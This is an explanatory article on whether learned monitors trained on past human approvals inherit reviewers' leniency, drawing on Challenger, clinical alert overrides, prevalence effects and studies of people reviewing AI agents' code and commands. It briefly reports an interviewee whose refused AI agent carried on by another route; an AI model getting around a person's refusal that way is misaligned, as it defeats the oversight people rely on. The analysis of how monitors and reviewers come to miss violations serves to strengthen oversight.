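# Do monitors trained on past human approvals inherit their reviewers' leniency?

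## Background: approval records as training data

A learned monitor is a model trained on past examples to decide which actions, transactions or messages to flag, block or let through. Organisations often take the examples from an approval record, the stored history of what their human reviewers approved, dismissed, changed or stopped. Suppose a company forbids its staff to send customer files outside the firm without encryption. A reviewer sees an unencrypted transfer to a long-standing supplier, judges it harmless and approves it, and nothing bad follows. After a year the reviewer has approved two hundred such transfers, all marked "acceptable" in the record. A model trained on this record will probably let such transfers through as well, although the rule still forbids them and nobody decided to relax it.

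### How a monitor learns from past decisions

Engineers build a monitor of this kind by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to cases that someone has already labeled. Each case describes one event, here perhaps by the sender, the recipient, the size of the file and whether it was encrypted. The label is usually "acceptable" or "violation". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible across the whole set. The finished model gives each new case a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags cases that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. With a threshold of 0.7, a transfer that scores 0.8 goes to a human and one that scores 0.3 goes through.

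The score estimates how likely a case of that description is to be labeled a "violation" in the record. A case is actually a violation if it breaks the stated rule or causes the harm the rule exists to prevent, whether or not anyone flagged it. Wherever reviewers let violations pass, the probability of the label differs from the probability of an actual violation.

Security teams already use systems that learn from past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, and proposes a different design. It reports that AACT imitates analysts who sort through alerts about possible intrusions, closing alerts that look benign and escalating critical ones. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites AACT as a deployment in a working security operations centre.

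Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a model to predict which personal data people would let AI agents share. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking a flight. They asked 205 people for their decisions in a range of scenarios, and the model predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier choices and those of similar participants. Its predictions matched the participants' decisions in 85.1% of cases, and in 94.4% of the cases where its confidence was high. With no history of the person's choices, it reached 66.9%. These figures measure agreement with the participants, who Wu and colleagues found often granted too much access or too little. Agreement is a sensible target for a model meant to serve a person's preferences, but a model meant to enforce a rule can raise its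 score on this measure by reproducing the excessive grants.

A monitor can let a violation through (a false negative) or flag an acceptable case (a false positive). Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. *REFINE* (2026), which describes an agent that dismisses false security alerts, formalizes this asymmetry: a missed threat leaves an intrusion undetected, while a false alarm that nobody closes merely stays in the analysts' queue. The stated goal is therefore to maximize accuracy while keeping recall, the share of real threats that the system escalates, at exactly 1.

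A monitor's recall, even a recall of 1, depends on whose labels it is measured against. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are true violations, and that reviewers stopped 20 of them and passed 30. The reviewers' tolerance, the probability that a reviewer lets a true violation pass, is 30/50, or 0.6. If the monitor flags exactly the 20 cases that the reviewers stopped, it has no false negatives and a recall of 1 against their labels. Against a reference standard, an independent judgement or outcome that can be used to score both reviewers and monitor, it has 30 false negatives and a recall of 0.4. Those 30 misses are inherited tolerance if they occurred because reviewers had passed similar cases in the monitor's training data. A test that uses the reviewers' own labels cannot detect inherited tolerance.

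### Normalization of deviance

Reviewers can have a tolerance of 0.6 without being lazy or corrupt. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when a group comes to treat a breach of its own standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard.

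Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the steel segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Nobody expected hot gas to touch the rings. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traces what happened after it did. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, but the damage did not come up at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted that margin and kept flying. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches. NASA's booster managers responded with a "launch constraint", which the project manager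 waived six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

In a finding directly relevant to approval records, the Presidential Commission reported that NASA's system followed up only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights. Once erosion had happened often enough to fall inside the data base, this major problem dropped out of the reports because it was familiar.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA, which had found many cracks, came to count only a blade that had broken through, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman complained of the "gradually decreasing strictness" of review criteria and compared relying on past success to Russian roulette. A model trained on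 the engine records under the later definition would have had no examples of failure to learn from.

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) rejects the roulette comparison. She began by looking for misconduct and closely studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations, but found that all three complied with NASA's rules. A waiver was a signed document that followed an extra engineering review, though the Commission read it as a way of brushing a constraint aside. Launch after launch, engineers identified the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and the safe return of the next mission made it a precedent. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

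Vaughan has better evidence about motive than the Commission's summary volume, since she worked through the archive behind it. In both accounts, each uneventful flight made the next approval easier. Her version is more worrying for anyone who plans to train a model on such a record, because reasoned, signed and compliant waivers look like good data.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan also explains why people who repeatedly saw the damage were not alarmed. The signals were mixed when a clean flight followed a damaged one, and weak when the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. When damage became frequent, people took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. She finds the same pattern in the foam debris that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

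Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw four organisational mechanisms from this literature:

- Production pressure gives people reasons to reduce the friction that safety checks cause, until those who urge caution have to prove the danger.
- False assurance from prior success treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy arises when division of labour and layers of reporting keep safety information from those who could act on it, without anyone intending to hide it.
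- Erosion of independent oversight sets in as regulators and the firms they regulate grow less adversarial and more collaborative.

Barkett and colleagues discuss AI developers as organisations, not trained monitors. Their case studies are Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. As they acknowledge, these cases can illustrate how the drift works but cannot show how often it ends badly, because all of them are known disasters.

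Applying the mechanisms to a review desk is a further inference. The inference is easy for production pressure and false assurance, because a reviewer with a long queue has reasons to approve and has usually seen earlier approvals turn out fine. Structural secrecy and weak oversight will vary with whether anyone checks approved cases and tells the reviewer the outcomes. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, makes the connection explicitly in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He argues that people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions start out doing a good job but soon do a poor one. That is a practitioner's judgement, and measuring how reviewers' standards change requires repeated observations of the same people or teams.

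### Reading an approval record

Someone has to turn a log's entries into labels before a monitor can be trained on them, and the word "override" makes this easy to get wrong. Barkett and colleagues use it in two opposite senses. They write that the pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft could not override the software pushing the nose down, meaning the pilots could not stop it. They also write that Boeing's internal culture overrode safety concerns, meaning the company went ahead despite them.

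An approval record can contain overrides of both agents and monitors, and the correct label depends on which one the reviewer overrode. If an agent proposes to delete a database and the reviewer stops it, the reviewer has overridden the agent, and the deletion should be labeled "violation". If a monitor flags the deletion and the reviewer dismisses the flag, the reviewer has overridden the monitor and let the deletion go ahead, so it enters the record as "acceptable". An engineer who gives every override the same label will mislabel one of the two groups.

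The approval rate is another tempting shortcut. A team that approves 99% of what it sees may look negligent, but the figure mixes the reviewers' tolerance with the quality of the cases that reach them. Let p be the share of cases that are true violations, t the reviewers' tolerance, and f the share of acceptable cases that they stop by mistake. The approval rate is then

(1 − p)(1 − f) + pt.

Two teams that never stop an acceptable case (f = 0) can have the same approval rate but differ in leniency. At the first, 1% of cases are violations and the reviewers stop all of them, so the approval rate is 99%. At the second, 5% of cases are violations and the reviewers approve four out of five of them, so the approval rate is 95% + 4%, again 99%. A rising approval rate is no easier to interpret, since the agents or staff under review may have improved.

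Reviewers can also relax a standard because they have learned something. The reviewer in the opening example may have noticed that the encryption rule was broader than it needed to be. Barkett and colleagues concede that the changes they found in AI companies' safety policies are consistent with both normalization and organisations adapting to experience. To tell the two apart, someone has to check approved cases against a reference standard, which seldom happens in ordinary work. Without that check, the data have what statisticians call selective labels, meaning that the true answer is known only for cases that an earlier decision caused someone to examine.

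Looking only at the cases that attracted attention can hide a strong pattern. The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures among the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it counted three incidents in the twenty flights at 66°F or above and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below.

### Three questions

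Whether a monitor copies its reviewers' leniency depends largely on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. A model has little to learn from random label errors, because they are unrelated to the kind of case. Systematic errors recur for the same kind of case, as with the unencrypted transfers to suppliers, so a model can learn them as readily as it learns the rule. Vaughan's work gives some reason to expect systematic errors. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her view that mistakes in organisations are "socially organized and systematically produced".

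A monitor trained on past approvals could let through a larger share of violations than its reviewers did. If reviewers pass six out of ten near-identical violations, a model that gives all ten the same score must, with a fixed threshold, either flag them all or pass them all. Passing them all would raise the miss rate from 60% to 100%. Copying alone would leave it at 60%, so evidence that a monitor has learned its reviewers' leniency does not show that it has become more lenient than they were.

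In a retraining loop, a monitor's decisions shape the records on which its next version trains, so its leniency may grow over successive versions. If cases that the monitor lets through are logged as "acceptable" without human review, the next version has more lenient examples than the last. But leniency can also hold steady, or decrease if reviewers keep finding and labelling what the monitor missed. Determining whether it grows requires comparing several versions against a reference standard that stays fixed while the records change.

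## How reviewers' standards change with repetition

Some of the longest records of people overriding warnings come from hospitals. When a clinician orders a drug that conflicts with an allergy in the patient's file, the ordering software shows an alert. The clinician can cancel the order or override the alert and proceed. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode about 50% of these alerts in 1995 and about 80% in 2002. A follow-up study, *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015), found that the rate for opioid painkillers had reached 89.7% by 2013.

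The forty-point rise overstates how much more lenient clinicians became, because the figures cover different sets of alerts. Those for 1995 and 2002 cover alerts for all drugs, while the 2013 figure covers only opioid alerts at two Boston hospitals. Clinicians override opioid alerts more often than most. Between 2004 and 2013 they overrode 88.8% of them, against 83.9% for all drugs. The all-drug rate therefore rose only about four points after 2002. The opioid rate rose from 85.1% at the start of the ten-year series to 89.7% at the end. Most of the overall increase came before 2002, a period covered by only two measurements.

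The number of opioid alerts also rose about fivefold, from 10,500 in 2004 to 55,048 in 2013, and many were weak. In 87% of cases the prescribed drug was only related to the one on the allergy list, such as oxycodone for a patient with a recorded codeine allergy. About 38% of the recorded reactions were probably side effects such as nausea. Some inpatient clinicians said they were reluctant to correct allergy lists, which they considered the primary care doctor's job, so an outdated entry could keep setting off the same alert.

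Clinicians overrode 87.8% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, nearly the same rate as for other reactions (89%). They were still reading at least some alerts, though, because they overrode 74% when the drug exactly matched the recorded allergen, against 91% for related drugs. If those two rates had stayed constant, the share of alerts that were exact matches would have had to fall by about 28 percentage points to produce the rise in the opioid series. Topaz and colleagues do not give that share for each year, but such a large fall seems unlikely, so clinicians' behaviour probably changed somewhat. They may not have become more tolerant, because many of the overrides may have been clinically right.

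### Overload and desensitisation

People often blame clinicians' high rates of overriding alerts on "alert fatigue", a term that covers two processes. Under overload, a clinician gets too many warnings to pick out the useful ones. Under desensitisation, each exposure to a warning weakens the response to the next. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the two against each other. Acceptance should depend on how much a clinician has to sift through if overload is the cause, whereas desensitisation should make acceptance highest when an alert is new and lower as the alert repeats.

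Ancker and colleagues used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records held about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers computed the share of alerts each clinician accepted and compared clinicians with one another. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any given reminder (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82).

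Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats (rate ratio 0.90, interval 0.86 to 0.95). Workload, measured by patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so any effect on those would have been hard to detect.

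To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders from their first month. Acceptance of only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. This counts against the idea that clinicians become less responsive to a particular reminder as it repeats. It is weaker evidence against a general decline in attention, since these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped responding to reminders long before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their overload analysis compares clinicians with each other, so it cannot show whether any individual clinician changed.

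When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This pattern resembles the precedents that Vaughan found at NASA. The first decision may have set the standard for the later ones, or the facts that justified it may not have changed.

### Experiments on gradual erosion

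Hospital records can't show what clinicians would have done with a different sequence of cases. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, controlled the sequence in a laboratory. In their first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and approved or rejected each estimate. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 fine for a bad approval. This imitated the position of an auditor with a financial reason to please the client.

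The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then estimates of about $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the group that had seen the gradual increase approved 52% of them and the other group approved 24%. In a second study, people who had seen the gradual increase later gave higher estimates of their own, $11.14 on average against $10.23. The gradual increase seems to have raised their own sense of what the jar held as well as their willingness to approve inflated estimates.

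This paper is no longer safe to rely on, though it would otherwise be the most direct evidence that small steps erode a reviewer's standard. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report the sources of the data in their joint papers, Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the original results of one of the studies, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud. Gino denies the allegations. *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) quotes her statement that she "did not commit any academic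 misconduct".

Other experiments on the "slippery slope" concern people's own cheating, and their results conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four in which getting away with minor infractions made serious ones easier to justify. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, describes four others that contradict the idea that misconduct escalates gradually. The laboratory evidence that reviewers' standards erode gradually is therefore thin, and historical cases such as NASA's remain the best support for that claim.

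### When violations are rare

A reviewer's standard can also change because violations are rare. Studies of many tasks have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Sensible decision-making can produce this effect without any lapse of attention. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each case looks and stops the case if the impression exceeds some cut-off. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should stop a case when the evidence favours "violation" over "acceptable" by a factor of more than

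(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss),

where p is again the share of cases that are violations. If the two mistakes cost the same, this factor is 1 when half of the cases are violations and 19 when 5% are.

A reviewer who adjusts to rare violations becomes much more tolerant of them. Assume that the impressions from violations and from acceptable cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best cut-off lets through 16% of violations when half of the cases are violations, and 68% when 5% are. The reviewer misses fewer violations in total at 5%, 34 per 1,000 cases instead of 79, but a model trained on the decisions made at 5% learns from data in which two-thirds of the violations are labelled "acceptable". If a miss is instead 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off at 5%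 again lets through only 16%.

*When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when fakes were rare, so professional experience does not seem to prevent this error. *You shall not pass* also tested people on rare fake IDs, and its results support the explanation that people gather less evidence before accepting that two faces match when fakes are rare. Its participants made more of these errors with comparatively high confidence, so asking reviewers how sure they are may not reveal the problem.

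Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. As they reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. Reviewers who behaved like this would become stricter as the staff or agents under review improved, and they would record more acceptable cases as violations. However, McDonagh and Sweeny (2025), in *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes*, report that judgments of emotion did not shift with how common anger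 was.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they learned after each image whether they had been right, rarity made them less willing to report disease. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and reversed slightly, though the reversal was not statistically significant. People who had just finished a block with rare disease and feedback were also less willing to report disease in the next block.

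A likely reason is that feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, reversed the shift. People became more willing to report targets and stayed so when targets became rare again. People without feedback have only their own answers to go by. *When experience does not promote expertise* suggests that this explains Levari and colleagues' result, because after a long run of "not blue" answers, people broaden what they count as blue to restore the balance.

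Most review desks fall between these conditions. An organisation can't tell reviewers the right answer after every case, because if it already knew the answers it would not need reviewers. Reviewers do get some feedback, but mostly about being too strict. Customers complain when a reviewer stops a legitimate payment, while a violation that a reviewer passes often goes unnoticed. Feedback that penalises only strictness should make reviewers more lenient. Reviewers are more likely to become stricter where they judge matters of degree such as rudeness, hear little about outcomes, and lose nothing by stopping a case. The definition of a hidden but clear-cut violation, such as a forged document, is hard to widen, so rarity should mainly make reviewers more likely to miss it.

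### Reviewers of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. It covers 11,429 reviews on public software projects from the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews that requested changes halved. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

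Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers also seemed to put in less effort. They left 22% fewer comments per review, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median time between an agent submitting a change and its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog. Meanwhile, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

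The agents' code may have improved, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge because they had no measure of its quality. Better code would raise approvals for agents but not for humans, and it would give reviewers less to comment on. Improvement could therefore also explain both observations that seem to favour habituation. The changes did not get smaller over the period, which is evidence against the tasks having become easier but only weak evidence about code quality.

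*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, makes a decline in care look less certain. It found that as reviewers gained experience, the comments they still wrote did not become shorter, less varied or less technical. The approval rate rose gradually. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a team that watched the wording of comments for early signs of leniency would probably notice it too late.

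### Four causes of a rising approval rate

An approval rate can rise because reviewers have become more tolerant, either from fatigue or because their norms have changed. It can also rise because violations make up a smaller share of the cases they see. This happens when staff or agents do better work, which gives reviewers good reason to trust it, or when the monitor flags more harmless cases.

Alert quality is the easiest to test, because an organisation can change it. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Changed norms would not explain such a drop. Reviewers also become more tolerant when alerts leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105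 of them. Permission prompts often showed a command without its effect on the files, so someone who approved a routine-looking setup script also approved whatever code was inside it. Other users had turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than trust. One interviewee had refused several of an agent's requests, saw it carry on by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. A person in that position has little reason to keep refusing, whether or not they trust the agent.

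The most informative test is for the organisation to insert known violations into the queue. If these stay equally difficult but reviewers miss more of them over time, the reviewers have become more tolerant. A few further checks help explain why.

| Cause | Do reviewers miss more planted violations? | What else would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Yes, especially late in a session | Reviewers stop the same cases after a rest |
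| Changed norms | Yes, of the familiar kinds | Rested reviewers still pass them, while newcomers who apply the written rule stop them |
| Better-founded trust | Possibly, if reviewers adjust to rarity | Careful checks of randomly chosen cases find fewer violations than before |
| Poorer alerts | Only if the alerts hide relevant facts | A smaller share of alerts is correct, and overrides fall when the useless ones go |

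These causes can occur together. Useless alerts tire people, and a run of harmless cases gives them good reason to trust the next one but also makes them less alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with planted dangerous commands, in which people blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people could also have reasonably expected the next command to be as harmless as the previous ones. Testing the same people again after a break would help separate the two explanations.

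Fatigue and changed standards also cause different kinds of label errors. A tired reviewer's mistakes depend largely on when a case arrives, so they are closer to random. A reviewer whose standards have changed approves the same kind of violation at any hour, so those errors are systematic.

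## What a model learns from lenient labels

A model trained on reviewers' flags learns how often they flag each kind of case. That rate includes both the violations they caught and the acceptable cases they flagged by mistake.

Let x stand for a kind of case, meaning all the cases that look the same in the data the model receives. The p, t and f in the earlier formula for the approval rate can differ from one kind to another, so they become p(x), t(x) and f(x). Given enough examples, a model fitted to their flags will give each case of that kind the score

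s(x) = p(x)(1 − t(x)) + (1 − p(x))f(x).

If reviewers made no mistakes, t and f would be 0 and the score would equal p(x), the true chance of a violation. With lenient reviewers, the effect on the score depends largely on whether t and f are the same for every kind of case.

### Equal leniency about everything

Tired reviewers who miss all kinds of violation equally often have a constant t. If f is constant too, the formula becomes

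s(x) = f + (1 − t − f)p(x).

When t + f is below 1, kinds of cases with a higher share of violations get higher scores, so the model ranks cases in the same order as it would with perfect labels. When t + f equals 1, reviewers flag violations and acceptable cases equally often, and every case gets the same score. When t + f is above 1, the order reverses.

Even when the ranking survives, the scores of likely violations are too low. If t is 0.6 and f is 0.1, a kind made up entirely of violations scores 0.4. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 then flags nothing at all, although its reviewers caught 40% of the violations. Random errors can therefore do serious harm even though they contain no pattern for a model to learn. To flag the cases that are more likely than not to be violations, the operator has to move the threshold to

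(1 − t + f)/2,

which here is 0.25. An operator who simply sends the hundred highest-scoring cases to a human each day needs no correction, because only the order matters.

Random errors also slow learning. With these values of t and f, the difference in score between any two kinds of case shrinks to 30% of what it would be with perfect labels. The number of examples needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the model needs about eleven times as many.

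If reviewers never stop an acceptable case, every flagged case is a real violation, and the approved cases are a mix of violations and acceptable cases. Learning from such data is called learning from positive and unlabelled data, where "positive" here means a violation. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) proves that if every violation has the same chance of being flagged, the learned score is the true probability of a violation multiplied by a constant c. For an approval record, c is 1 − t, where t is the share of violations that reviewers approve, and the right threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.5c.

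Elkan and Noto also found a way to estimate c, the share of positives that get labelled, without checking any unlabelled cases. They average the model's scores over labelled positives that it did not train on. In a simulation where one positive in five had a label, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.1928. A company could use this method to measure its reviewers' leniency from past decisions alone. But the estimate is right only if the flagged cases are unmistakable, with p(x) equal to 1. Suppose 80% of the cases of some kind are violations and reviewers catch 75% of those. The model then scores the flagged cases at 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75), so the method puts c at 0.6 instead of 0.75 and makes the reviewers look more lenient than they are.

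When reviewers make both kinds of mistake, the monitor has to learn from noisy labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) measured both error rates for language models that label social media posts. Zephyr passed 72.9% of offensive posts as harmless and wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless ones. On hate speech, Mistral missed only 5.1% but flagged 60.4% of the tweets that were not hateful. If these rates held for every kind of post, neither set of labels would distort a monitor's ranking of posts, but a monitor trained on Zephyr's labels would need a threshold of about 0.15, and one trained on Mistral's about 0.78. However, an average of 72.9% can hide large differences between kinds of post, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

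### Leniency about one kind of case

Suppose the company that forbids unencrypted transfers of customer files trains a monitor on 1,400 reviewed transfers. Of the unencrypted transfers, 80% break the rule because they contain customer data. Of the encrypted ones, 5% break it because the encryption is too weak. Reviewers wrongly stop 10% of acceptable transfers of every kind. They miss 90% of violations involving long-standing suppliers, whom they have come to trust, and 25% of other violations.

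| Kind of transfer | Cases | Violations | Tolerance | Violations reviewers catch | Model's score | Violations monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unencrypted, to a new recipient | 200 | 160 | 0.25 | 120 | 0.62 | 160 |
| B: unencrypted, to a long-standing supplier | 400 | 320 | 0.90 | 32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C: encrypted | 800 | 40 | 0.25 | 30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| All | 1,400 | 520 | 0.65 | 182 | | 160 |

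With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags every transfer to a new recipient and nothing else. It catches the 40 violations that reviewers missed in that group but misses the 62 they caught in the other two groups, so it catches 22 fewer overall. It still makes fewer mistakes, 400 compared with their 426, because it raises 40 false alarms and they raised 88. A company comparing the two on accuracy would conclude that the monitor was an improvement.

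Lowering the threshold does not help much. The mostly harmless encrypted transfers score higher than the supplier transfers, so at a threshold of 0.12 the monitor flags 800 more cases, finds 40 more violations and still passes every supplier transfer. It catches the supplier transfers only if the threshold falls below 0.10, and then it flags everything. With correct labels, the unencrypted transfers would all score 0.8, and the monitor could catch 480 violations by flagging 600 cases.

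Of the monitor's 360 misses, 320 result from leniency toward suppliers that it learned from reviewers. If reviewers had treated suppliers like new recipients, the monitor would have scored supplier transfers at 0.62 and flagged them all. The other 40 misses were encrypted transfers, where violations are so unlikely that the monitor would have missed them even with perfect labels.

Supplier transfers score below the 0.5 threshold once reviewers' tolerance for them exceeds 0.4, even though reviewers at that point still stop most of the violations. They score below the encrypted transfers once tolerance exceeds about 0.86.

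At 0.9, reviewers stop 10% of the violations among supplier transfers and 10% of the acceptable cases, so the labels are useless for telling the two apart. The score would be 0.10 whether all of these transfers broke the rule or none did. Nobody could tell from the flags alone that the reviewers had become lenient.

*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes learning from positives that are labelled at unequal rates as particularly challenging. Existing methods must either estimate each positive's chance of being labelled, here 1 − t(x), or make restrictive assumptions about how the labels arise. A labeller's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much bias its errors cause. In the simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which imitates a drug study with AI-labelled patient records, labellers with similar accuracy biased the study's conclusions by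 very different amounts. Even a highly accurate labeller can cause substantial bias if its errors are related to the variables under study.

### What the model can tell apart

Whether a model inherits a systematic error also depends on its inputs. Suppose the company's data did not include the recipient, so the model could not distinguish transfers to suppliers from transfers to newcomers. It would learn one score for all 600 unencrypted transfers, about 0.27, well above the 0.13 for encrypted ones. With a threshold of 0.2, this monitor would catch 480 violations, while one trained with the recipient data would still catch only 160. In practice, a model could often infer the recipient from other details, such as the time or the type of file.

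*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general result, for linear models and squared error, about a "student" that learns from the labels of one or more imperfect supervisors. In the simplest version, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and none of the rest, on top of whatever error it would make with perfect labels. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

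Li and Cai also show why a company cannot find the representable part by studying its labels. If the true answer shifts in one direction and every supervisor's error shifts equally in the other, the labels stay the same. Comparing supervisors shows where their errors differ, but not any error they all share. Reviewers who all trust the same suppliers, for example, will agree closely. Li and Cai's proof covers only linear models, but this point applies to any model, since no model can recover a difference that is absent from its data.

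### Models of human judges

In early psychological studies, models of experts' decisions usually did better than the experts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores. The formulas used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses, yet 86% of them matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better than the psychologists they imitated.

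Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, whereas a formula always rates them the same way. Modelling the psychologist therefore removes random error but keeps the effect of any mistaken belief the psychologist has about which scores matter.

The psychologists' mistaken beliefs lowered their accuracy more than their inconsistency did. The best linear formula for predicting the diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46. The average psychologist's formula had a correlation of 0.68 with that best formula, so its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.46 × 0.68, or 0.31. Wrong weights therefore account for the drop from 0.46 to 0.31. The further drop to 0.28, the psychologists' own correlation, comes from inconsistency, partly offset by valid insights that a linear formula could not express. Imitating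 the psychologists closed only about a sixth of the gap between them and the best formula.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model had little left to improve. A monitor trained on many reviewers' decisions also averages out their individual lapses, so it may well beat the typical reviewer, but it keeps the errors they share. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too.

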